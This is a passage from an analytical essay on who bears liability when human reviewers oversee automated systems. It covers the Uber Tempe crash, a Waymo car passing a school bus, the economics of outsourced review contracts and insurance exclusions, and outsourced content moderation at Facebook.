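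The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, too late for the car to stop. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and left that braking to Vasquez. Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

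The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to slow down. When the police drove the same car along the same road a few nights later, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks badly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave operators a tablet that simplified the second person's work and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers usually checked the video only after someone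 reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones, and fired nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system would have avoided her in 17 of them, with no help from the driver, and would have cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

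### Who was punished for Herzberg's death?

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked Yavapai County to decide whether to bring charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company. She returned the case to Maricopa County for further review and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

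Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

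Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided how to divide responsibility for the damages. Federal law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in damages suits, so a family that went to trial would have to prove the company's failings with other evidence.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, one of the people who answer such requests for Waymo from an office. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

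This is the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the incident. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. The question should have been easy in clear daylight, but the NTSB has not published what the assistant could see on the screen.

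Waymo already knew that its software had trouble with school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again before it had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo updated the software in 3,067 cars and said that these included every affected one. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator has since examined happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The car in Austin might therefore have driven on too early even without the wrong answer. Asking a person may also have been a sensible precaution, and the person got it wrong.

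Waymo's public position, in *Advice, not control* (2026), is that remote assistants only give advice, which the car can use or reject. They don't watch the cars continuously, so an assistant has no chance to stop a car that is about to make a mistake unless the software first sends a request for help. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

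### What did the companies tell Senator Markey?

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) summarises the replies. None of the companies would disclose how often its assistants intervene. Only Waymo used assistants overseas, with about half of them in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla said its staff could drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

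Information typically took 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an assistant overseas, compared with 150 milliseconds for an assistant in the US. The difference is unlikely to matter much, because Waymo's assistants take several seconds to read and answer a question. Markey's staff treated it as a safety risk, which it could be for a person steering a car remotely. They also asked whether the assistant in the Austin incident had lacked an American licence or received an outdated picture. The NTSB places that assistant in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against using staff abroad.

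The refusal to disclose how often assistants intervene seems more serious, because ten wrong answers a month would be alarming out of 100, but much less so out of a million. Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate and said he would propose legislation on assistants' location and qualifications, delays, and reporting, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

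In its letter, also published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it oversees its overseas assistants "through vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision". This suggests that vendors employ the assistants in the Philippines, though Waymo did not say so directly. It did not say who employs the assistants in Michigan and Arizona, so the one who answered "No" may work for Waymo or for a contractor.

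Waymo was clearer about what happens to an assistant who makes a mistake. It "imposes instant decertification", and the assistant must complete remedial training before returning to live work. Waymo also judges assistants on correctness and handling time, so an assistant who spends longer on a difficult picture to try to get it right may score worse on handling time.

### What if the Waymo car had hit a child?

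Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the regulator the injuries were minor (NHTSA (2026)). Suppose instead that the car in Austin had seriously injured a child who was crossing to the bus.

If the assistant was Waymo's employee, Waymo would be vicariously liable for any carelessness in the assistant's answer. The family would probably win, unless the video was so poor that a careful person could have made the same mistake. The assistant would be liable too, but the family would gain nothing by suing someone with far less money than Waymo. Waymo would gain little by blaming the assistant, because it would have to pay for the assistant's carelessness anyway.

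If a contractor employed the assistant, Waymo could argue that the contractor alone should be liable for the mistake. The family could reply that Waymo kept control of the work, since it called its supervision of vendors direct and decides who may answer which questions. They could also argue that Waymo's product was at fault, because the car correctly stopped but then acted on a wrong answer. Waymo would have trouble denying responsibility for the car's decision, because it told Markey that its software is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". A 2017 Texas law also treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. Waymo would therefore have a legal duty to stop for the bus whoever employed the assistant, although that law does not itself determine who owes damages.

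The family would also have a good claim against the contractor. The assistant, unlike a reviewer who misses a chatbot's mistake, apparently increased the risk, because the car was stopped until the assistant's wrong answer set it moving. Increasing the risk would satisfy one of the conditions in section 324A of the Second Restatement.

So Waymo would probably have to pay in either case, and the assistant's employment status would mostly affect how difficult the family's lawsuit was and whether a contractor paid part of the damages. A criminal charge against the assistant seems unlikely. Criminal negligence in Texas requires a gross departure from ordinary care, and one wrong answer given in a few seconds is much harder to describe that way than streaming television while supervising a moving car.

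The assistant's position would be worse if the law treated remote assistants as drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that supplying even one necessary input can be enough to make somebody a driver. He suggests that a car requesting help may briefly drop to a level of automation at which a human is supposed to supervise the driving. His argument usefully challenges companies that play down their reliance on people, but it could also place a driver's legal duties on somebody who has no brake pedal and did not choose when to become involved. Waymo's insistence that the car is always in charge is convenient for its marketing, but an injured child's family could use that claim to argue that the company is responsible.

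### Are these reviewers "moral crumple zones"?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

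*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar concern about the AI Act's rules on human oversight. It cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. Fink also sees a risk that other safeguards will weaken as reliance on human oversight grows. Uber did much the same when it ran its cars without Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the person in the driver's seat.

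The Tempe case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez was the only person convicted, while the company that had removed her colleague and rarely checked the videos faced no charges. But she had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view, so she did have control when it mattered, and she was breaking a rule that Uber had taught her. She deserved some blame. It is harder to defend giving her all of the criminal blame, especially as the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber should have planned for a typical effect. Experiments on attention, which a later section covers, support the NTSB's finding.

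The Austin assistant had much less control than Vasquez, with one question to answer and no way to stop the car afterwards. So far, the blame has not fallen on the assistant. The NTSB has not published a name, the road safety regulator is investigating Waymo's software, and Markey has criticised the companies. This may be because the car injured nobody, or because it is hard for the public to blame an anonymous worker more than a thousand miles away. But Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, so it could quickly identify the assistant if it wanted to point to a human error.

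In Tempe, the safety driver took the blame, but Uber paid the family. Elish's idea is therefore a better guide to who loses a job, a reputation or their liberty than to who pays damages. Reviewers with a professional licence, such as the radiologist who missed the tumour, have more to lose than most because their regulator can revoke it.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D apply Elish's idea to office work. They imagine an AI agent that handles loans and proposes freezing some borrowers' accounts, while one person reviews about 300 proposals a day. They argue that if some of the approved freezes turn out to be discriminatory, the lender is still answerable for them, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly. They present this as their view of what the law should say, because "no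 court has yet apportioned responsibility" between the company that runs an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions.

Their view is persuasive for someone who has to approve 300 proposals a day, but too generous to a reviewer who, like Vasquez, was watching television. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know about quotas, training and staffing as well as who clicked "approve". Federal investigators collected and published that information in Tempe. A reviewer who approves a wrong dose or an unlawful loan refusal is unlikely to get such an investigation, and would have to obtain the evidence from the employer or its client.

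## Does it matter who is liable if contracts can move the cost?

A court may order a company that outsources its review to pay an injured patient, but the company's contract with the review vendor may require the vendor to reimburse it. Or the contract could require the company to cover any damages that a court awards against the vendor. Economists have found that it makes little difference who is liable in the first place if both parties can pay, both can see how carefully the reviewers work, and they can negotiate easily. Outsourced review often fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

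Take the clinics that pay a vendor to check their chatbot's answers about doses. Suppose careful review would cost the vendor an extra $100,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $200,000 a year to $50,000. That $150,000 reduction exceeds the $100,000 cost, so careful review is worth having. For simplicity, assume at first that whoever is liable pays for every such harm, even if the reviewers were careful.

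### When the choice makes no difference

If the vendor is liable and has plenty of money, it will review carefully, because careful review costs less than the expected damages it prevents. It will then charge the clinics for the review and the remaining risk. If the clinics are liable, they will pay the vendor for careful review and bear the remaining risk themselves.

| Yearly amounts | Vendor liable | Clinics liable |
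|---|---|---|
| Extra fee the clinics pay the vendor | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected damages the vendor pays | $50,000 | $0 |
| Expected damages the clinics pay | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total extra cost to the clinics | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The patients get the same care and compensation under either rule. Sykes explains in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that the parties can recreate any arrangement they would have made under one rule by agreeing to repay each other under the second. Kraakman, in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), traces the standard analysis to Sykes and to Lewis Kornhauser, who published a similar model in 1982. Both concluded that the rule matters when the party doing the work may be unable to pay, or when the parties cannot easily shift liability by contract.

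Bargaining can be too expensive even when everyone has money. Two companies negotiating a small review contract may not think it worth paying lawyers to settle who pays for a harm with a 2% chance of happening, so the cost stays with whoever the law makes liable. Sykes thought the law could spare them this bargaining by making the hirer liable, since the hirer is usually richer and can insure more cheaply. That argument supports making large AI developers liable for small vendors, but not making a small clinic liable for a multinational it hires.

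### What if the vendor cannot pay?

Most of the trouble comes from vendors with little money. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. For example, someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount under a $100,000 judgment as under a $30,000 one.

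Suppose the vendor has $1 million in assets. Careful review still prevents $150,000 of expected harm, but it saves the vendor only $15,000 (1.5% of $1 million), so the vendor does not spend the $100,000 that careful review costs. It would need assets of about $6.7 million before careful review paid for itself.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the vendor is liable only for negligence, because taking care then frees the vendor from liability altogether instead of just reducing the chance of an accident. In the example, care would save the vendor $20,000 (2% of $1 million). The vendor would need $5 million in assets to find care worthwhile, far more than the $1 million it has.

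A judgment-proof vendor can also attract clients by charging less. If only the vendor is liable, a solvent and careful vendor has to charge the clinics an extra $150,000. The vendor with $1 million can skip the careful review and add only $20,000 for its expected damages, so its quote is $130,000 lower. Injured patients can expect to go without $180,000 of compensation a year (2% of the $9 million that the vendor cannot pay). Sykes notes that a legal scholar pointed out in 1935 that businesses might deliberately choose judgment-proof contractors.

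The usual rule on independent contractors makes this worse. It discourages companies from supervising their contractors closely and encourages them to hire judgment-proof ones, as Arlen and MacLeod argue in *Beyond master-servant* (2005).

Making the clinics liable would remove the attraction of the cheap vendor, and even an uncertain risk of liability might be enough. The cheap vendor saves the clinics $130,000 in fees but exposes them to expected damages of $180,000 a year multiplied by the chance that a court makes them pay whatever the vendor cannot. If that chance is above about 72%, they do better with a solvent vendor. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, uses similar reasoning to explain what American oil companies did after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress and many states greatly increased liability for spills, and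 the major oil companies began to carry more of their own crude oil in American waters, both in total and as a share. Observers had predicted that responsible carriers would instead leave the trade to operators with old ships and no money.

Other industries have behaved differently from oil shipping. Brooks cites a study that linked a rise of about 20% in the number of small American corporations to efforts to evade liability for slow-acting hazards. He also cites James Rebitzer's finding that petrochemical companies commonly contracted out the safety training and supervision of some workers, even though the companies were often better placed to do it themselves. Outsourced AI review is probably closer to these cases than to oil shipping. People can see a wrecked tanker and find out whose oil it carried, but a patient may never learn that anyone was supposed to check the chatbot's answer.

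The hiring company should not always bear the cost. Kraakman warns that making a hirer liable for a contractor it cannot monitor may reduce safety, if the contractor then expects to pay less for its own carelessness. If a three-doctor practice hires a multinational review company, the review company is the one that has money to lose and can improve the work.

### Paying for care that the client cannot see

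Now suppose the clinics are liable and can pay. If they can verify that the vendor reviews carefully, they will pay the extra $100,000 and save $150,000 in expected damages. But if verification costs more than the remaining $50,000 a year, they will do better to accept careless review.

When the client can check the vendor's work at little cost, Sykes thinks the contract can be simple. The client tells the vendor what to do and withholds the fee if the vendor doesn't do it. The vendor's lack of money hardly matters, because the penalty is a fee the client has not yet paid.

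A client that cannot observe the vendor's work can only reward the vendor when no harm occurs and penalise it when harm does. A vendor that skimps saves $100,000 and raises the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points, so it will take care only if it stands to lose about $6.7 million from a harm. The vendor has only $1 million, so the clinics would have to promise it a bonus of about $5.7 million for every year without a harm, which is far more than the $150,000 of expected harm that its care would prevent.

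The client would not learn much about the reviewers from the vendor's record either. A careless vendor with a 2% chance of an accident each year has an even chance of going 34 years without one, so a clean record is a weak reason to renew the contract.

Occasional spot checks are a good compromise. If they have a 50% chance of exposing a careless vendor during the year, the clinics need to put only a little over $200,000 of the vendor's fee at stake. Skimping would then save the vendor $100,000 but lose it more than that on average. This is much more realistic than a bonus of several million dollars, provided that the checks test whether reviewers notice mistakes and not just whether they finish on time.

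Holding the client liable can still do some good when it cannot observe the vendor's care. Kraakman points out that a liable client faces the full cost of the activity and so has a reason to do less of it. If the chatbot's dosing advice earns the clinics $120,000 a year but exposes them to $200,000 in expected damages, they will stop offering it. If only a judgment-proof vendor is liable, the clinics will probably keep offering it, even though it does more harm than good.

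### What if nobody traces the harm to the review?

So far the example has assumed that every harm leads to a successful claim. In practice, a patient may blame the illness, or the logs may not show who approved the answer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never get caught from those who cannot pay.

Suppose only 40% of failures can be traced to the review. Careful review then saves the solvent clinics only $60,000 in expected damages (40% of $150,000), so they stop paying the extra $100,000 for it. Under a negligence rule it would save them $80,000, which is still less than the extra cost. Patients would therefore get careless review even if everyone involved were solvent and fully able to verify the work.

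The textbook remedy is to multiply the damages by one divided by the chance of being held liable. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, so a court that traced a $10 million harm to the review would award $25 million. Careful review would again save the clinics $150,000 a year. A multiplier of about 1.7 would be just enough to justify spending the $100,000 on review, but with the full 2.5 the clinics would face the whole expected cost of the harm and have the right incentive to take other precautions too.

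Multiplying damages to make up for untraced harms gives a vendor with only $1 million no more reason to take care. If 40% of harms are traced, care saves that vendor $6,000 a year whether the award is $10 million or $25 million, because it can pay no more than $1 million either way. Courts also don't normally multiply damages for ordinary carelessness. American courts can award punitive damages, but generally only for something worse, such as malice or recklessness.

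The 40% chance of tracing also depends partly on the company. Suppose the damages multiplier is 2.5 and the clinics can cut that chance to 20% by keeping fewer records. Careful review would then cost them $125,000 a year, including $25,000 in expected damages, while careless review would cost $100,000, all of it expected damages. Their cheapest option would be to keep poor records and buy careless review. Kraakman describes a similar argument by Chu and Qian, who found that a company liable for its agents' negligence has a strong incentive to withhold what its own monitoring reveals. A multiplier therefore works well only if the company cannot affect the chance of being caught, or if courts penalise missing records separately.

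Making the hiring company liable for the whole chain can also make it more likely that a harm is traced to the person who caused it. Kraakman credits Kornhauser with the point that outsiders may know that one of a firm's agents caused a harm without being able to tell which. If the clinics are liable for the vendor and its subcontractor, the patient does not have to find out which night-shift reviewer approved the dose. The clinics are much better placed to find out and to act on what they learn.

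### What do review contracts reward?

Companies seldom publish their contracts with review vendors, but contracts for AI software give some idea of how suppliers protect themselves. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites an unnamed study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, often at the monthly subscription fee, and only 17% promised that their products complied with regulations. The article also reports that many contracts require the customer to indemnify the vendor, including against claims of discrimination. These figures cover AI vendors, not firms that supply human reviewers, which often have less bargaining power.

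If the vendor indemnifies the clinics and has enough money to pay, it bears the cost of bad review even when a court holds the clinics liable, so it has a reason to take care. If the vendor has only $1 million, the clinics can recover at most $1 million of a $10 million judgment. They may not try, because suing the vendor and finding its assets costs money. Sykes cites evidence from the 1940s and 1950s that hirers very rarely enforced their rights to repayment from their agents. Companies probably pursue other companies more readily than their own employees, but an indemnity from a poor vendor is still worth much less than the amount it promises to cover.

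Under an indemnity in the other direction, the clinics promise to pay any damages awarded against the vendor. The vendor then loses its financial reason to avoid harm, however rich it is. The patient can still sue the vendor or the clinic, because their contract does not bind her.

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. If the vendor earns $600,000 a year from the clinics and caps its liability to them at that amount, careful review saves it only $9,000 a year in expected payments (1.5% of $600,000). A vendor with $100 million in the bank would then have less reason to take care than an uncapped vendor with $1 million. The cap does not limit what an injured patient can claim from the vendor directly, but if she can sue only the clinics, it may limit the total the vendor has to pay.

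Liability caps can be reasonable. A vendor that earns $600,000 would be foolish to accept a $10 million risk without charging much more, and the clinics may be better able to bear that risk. But clients that agree to a low cap need another way to make the vendor careful, such as checking its work and withholding part of the fee when the work is poor.

The way the client pays can easily do the opposite. Suppose it pays 50 cents for each answer reviewed, and a reviewer costs the vendor $20 an hour. At 80 seconds per answer, a reviewer checks 45 answers an hour and brings in $22.50, which leaves the vendor $2.50. At 40 seconds per answer, the reviewer brings in $45 and leaves the vendor $25. The vendor makes ten times as much per hour by halving the time spent on each answer, unless the client notices that the work has become worse.

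The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in 1991. If an employer can measure only some parts of a job, stronger rewards for those parts draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid for test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. A fixed wage can then work better than rewarding what is easy to count. The same reasoning suggests that a client should pay reviewers by the hour if it can count their decisions but cannot tell whether they have read what they approve.

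Speed targets cause the same trouble as payment per item. A vendor that pays a penalty unless it returns 95% of answers within two minutes will focus on speed. The next section describes the targets that content moderators have worked under.

If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, a reviewer can meet a 98% accuracy target by approving everything without reading it. A target for catching planted errors is better, but the client should also count the correct answers that reviewers reject. Otherwise, the vendor can catch every planted error by rejecting everything that looks slightly unusual.

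### Why are insurers excluding AI?

Insurance could make up for a vendor's lack of money, but Shavell found that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it. Full cover for the careless vendor would cost about $200,000 a year at a fair price. Without insurance the vendor expects to lose only $20,000 a year, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on patients. Such a vendor will mostly buy insurance because a client or the law requires it.

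Whether insurance makes the vendor more careful depends on whether the insurer can verify careful review. If it can, it can reduce the premium by $150,000, and the vendor will spend $100,000 on careful review to get the reduction. If it cannot, a fully insured vendor has no financial reason to take care. Shavell thought insurers could more easily verify that a company had installed a safety device than that it had trained its staff well. The quality of human review depends mostly on training, time and attention, so it is probably hard for insurers to verify.

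Insurers have also begun to withdraw cover. For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), this began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes two narrower versions. One applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, and the other to bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

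The insurer Berkley had already gone further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It is meant for policies that cover company directors, the managers of benefit plans, and errors in professional services. A review vendor is most likely to be covered by the last kind. The exclusion, quoted in full in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, applies to claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", expressly including claims about inadequate procedures or training relating to AI. Someone injured because a vendor's reviewers approved a wrong dose would allege those same failings.

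Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Lyons points out that a single badly adjusted AI system on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The insurer then gets thousands of similar claims at once, and it has little past data for setting a price. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, also found nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021.

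It is unclear how these exclusions apply when a person was supposed to catch the AI's mistake. The vendor would argue that the patient's injury arose from a reviewer's carelessness, and its insurer that it arose from a chatbot's answer. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) argues that courts should read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. But Jones Day was writing for policyholders, and "arising out of" is a broad phrase. The insurer would therefore have a reasonable argument under the ISO wording and a stronger one under Berkley's. In July 2026 there was still no leading court decision on such exclusions. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

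It is also unclear how many insurers will use the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped to write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them, but a lawyer who handles insurance disputes had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. The start-up Armilla, working with the Lloyd's market in London, and the reinsurer Munich Re already sell policies designed for AI risks.

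If a vendor with $1 million in assets loses a $10 million policy because its insurer excludes AI, an injured patient may go without $9 million. The exclusion could also make the vendor more or less careful. If the insurer had been checking the vendor's work and pricing accordingly, the exclusion removes the vendor's main reason to be careful. But suppose a vendor has $8 million of its own and its insurer never checks its work. While the policy covers every loss, careful review saves the vendor nothing. Once the insurer excludes AI, careful review saves the vendor $120,000 a year (1.5% of $8 million), so it will spend the $100,000 that the review costs. Patients would be safer, although those who were injured could collect only $8 million.

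### Can a promise to pay prove that the reviewers are real?

A vendor with attentive reviewers and one whose reviewers routinely approve everything can show a client the same training certificates. If clients can't tell the two apart, the good vendor will struggle to charge more. In a theoretical paper from September 2026, the compliance consultant Bauer argues that the good vendor can prove its quality by promising to pay a large sum if its people fail, since that promise is cheap only for a vendor that rarely fails.

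Bauer sets three conditions. First, the sum must be large enough to compensate the client on average, even though the client cannot always prove the failure. If the loss is *v* and the chance of proving the failure is θ, the vendor must promise at least *v* ÷ θ. For a $10 million loss and a 40% chance of proof, that is $25 million, the same figure as the multiplied damages. Second, the vendor must be able to pay, or the promise proves nothing. Third, courts must be willing to enforce it.

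A client is less likely to be able to prove a failure if the people checking an AI system rely on another AI tool built on the same underlying model, because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the client could prove 80% of failures if the checks were fully independent, and shared errors hide half of those. The chance of proof drops to 40%, and the amount the vendor must promise to pay rises from $12.5 million to $25 million.

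Enforcement is an obstacle because common-law courts refuse to enforce penalties for breach of contract. On Bauer's reading, American courts will not enforce an agreed sum that exceeds compensation for the loss. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party enforcing it. In one of the two cases the court decided, that interest was the smooth running of a car park. Bauer suggests that a client could have a similar interest in having capable people oversee an AI system, but knows of no court that has accepted this.

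The model also describes a feedback between courts and the market. Bauer assumes that courts will protect the client's interest only if such promises separate good vendors from bad ones, but the promises can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them. In the version meant to represent England, people come to expect courts to enforce payment of either the actual loss only or four times the loss, with a tipping point at 1.77 times. If insurance exclusions leave vendors unable to pay 1.77 times the value of the work for long enough, expectations fall to the lower level and stay there even after insurers restore cover.

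A computer has checked the core of the proof, so that part of the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The assumptions about courts are much less secure. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources and a companion paper but did not estimate them statistically, and judges may never reason about whole markets as the model requires. The three basic conditions do not depend on any of this, and they show why no one should rely on a $25 million promise from a vendor with $1 million.

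Bauer also accepts that parties can avoid the rule against penalties by drafting the contract differently, so the loss from strict courts is no greater than the cost of redrafting. The rule applies to sums due on a breach, not to the price of the service. The clinics could therefore pay a basic fee, plus $200,000 only if the reviewers catch enough planted errors. The vendor could afford that contract, and it would lose the $200,000 for careless review whether or not a patient was harmed.

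## What did the outsourcing of content moderation show?

Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) have long paid outside firms to do most of their human content moderation, which means deciding which posts stay up and which come down. AI companies now pay outside firms to review chatbot conversations in much the same way. Moderators had seconds for each decision, and at some sites their own employer scored their accuracy. The law has made it much easier to sue over harm to the moderators than over harm from the posts they missed.

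### How was the work organised?

Facebook at first moderated its own content, and around 2009 a team of 12 worked from a single page of rules. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, dates the move to outside firms to 2010, when users were making more complaints than the team could handle. Facebook chose these firms because they cost less and offered more flexibility. By 2020 about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them.

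Facebook kept control of the rules, which a policy team of more than 100 wrote in great detail to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Vendors such as Accenture, Cognizant, Genpact and Majorel hired the moderators who applied them at more than 20 sites around the world. According to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023), Sama, an American company with a large office in Nairobi, supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa.

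Each moderator worked through a queue of posts that users or AI systems had flagged. Christopher Gray, who joined the vendor CPL in Dublin in 2017, had eight days of training. He then pressed one of three buttons for each post, to ignore it, delete it, or mark it as disturbing. He told Barrett that his team leaders expected him to take 30 to 60 seconds per post and finish 600 to 800 in a shift. When the queue backed up, he handled 1,000. An Ethiopian moderator at Sama, whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, had 60 to 70 seconds per post and earned less than $2 an hour.

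Facebook told Barrett that its vendors did not enforce quotas and that they encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed. But Gray and Wabe worked for different vendors on different continents and described much the same pace, so the moderators' account is easier to believe than Facebook's.

Facebook also set each site an accuracy target, generally 98%. Quality auditors re-examined moderators' decisions and marked them right or wrong. At CPL the auditors worked for the vendor, so the vendor's own staff produced the score Facebook used to judge it. Moderators also had to pick the right reason from a long menu, and could lose a point for picking the wrong one even when they correctly deleted a post.

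The score therefore measured agreement with an auditor. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead and marked the decision wrong, and the picture went back up.

Moderators could dispute their marks, and they had good reason to. Gray and a colleague said CPL let them go because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, disputes would raise a score of 94% to 98%, which could turn a failing score into a passing one. The auditors may have been wrong that often, but then their original marks were a poor measure of accuracy. A former police officer who moderated at the Tampa site said these disputes led to shouting and occasionally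 a fist fight.

### How good were the decisions?

In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that moderators got more than 10% of their decisions wrong. Barrett applied that rate to the three million items that users and AI systems flagged each day to estimate 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate assumes that people reviewed every flagged item. If every site had met the 98% accuracy target, the same calculation would give 60,000. Either the sites were missing their target by a wide margin or their scores overstated their accuracy.

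In 2017 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, collected posts that readers thought Facebook had judged wrongly and asked the company about 49 of them. Most were posts that readers considered hate speech but Facebook had left up. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 cases, or 45%. Readers had submitted the posts because they looked like mistakes, so the error rate across the whole platform was certainly much lower.

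Reporters who interviewed moderators at vendor sites found many reasons for mistakes. Barrett cites a 2019 Bloomberg News report that many moderators at an Accenture site in Austin, Texas, gave the work as little attention as they could and streamed films while doing it. The technology magazine The Verge reported that a quality auditor at a Cognizant site in Phoenix began bringing a gun to work after colleagues threatened him over disputed marks.

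Some moderators could not read the posts. Facebook supported more than 100 languages in 2020, while its moderators together understood more than 50 and relied on translation software for others. In Myanmar, the military and allied Buddhist groups used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. During the ethnic cleansing that followed, Facebook had at most a few Burmese-speaking moderators, who worked for a vendor outside the country. United Nations investigators said in March 2018 that Facebook had played a "determining role". Outsourcing was probably not the main cause of this failure, because a vendor could have hired more Burmese speakers if Facebook had paid for them. Facebook later said it had arranged for more than 100 Burmese speakers to be hired.

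Barrett's report warrants some caution. Its subtitle is *A Call to End Outsourcing*, and it draws heavily on accounts from former moderators, some of whom were suing Facebook. Facebook would not let Barrett visit a site or talk to current moderators. Facebook's vice-president for outsourced operations, Arun Chandra, said many vendor sites were better than the company's own offices.

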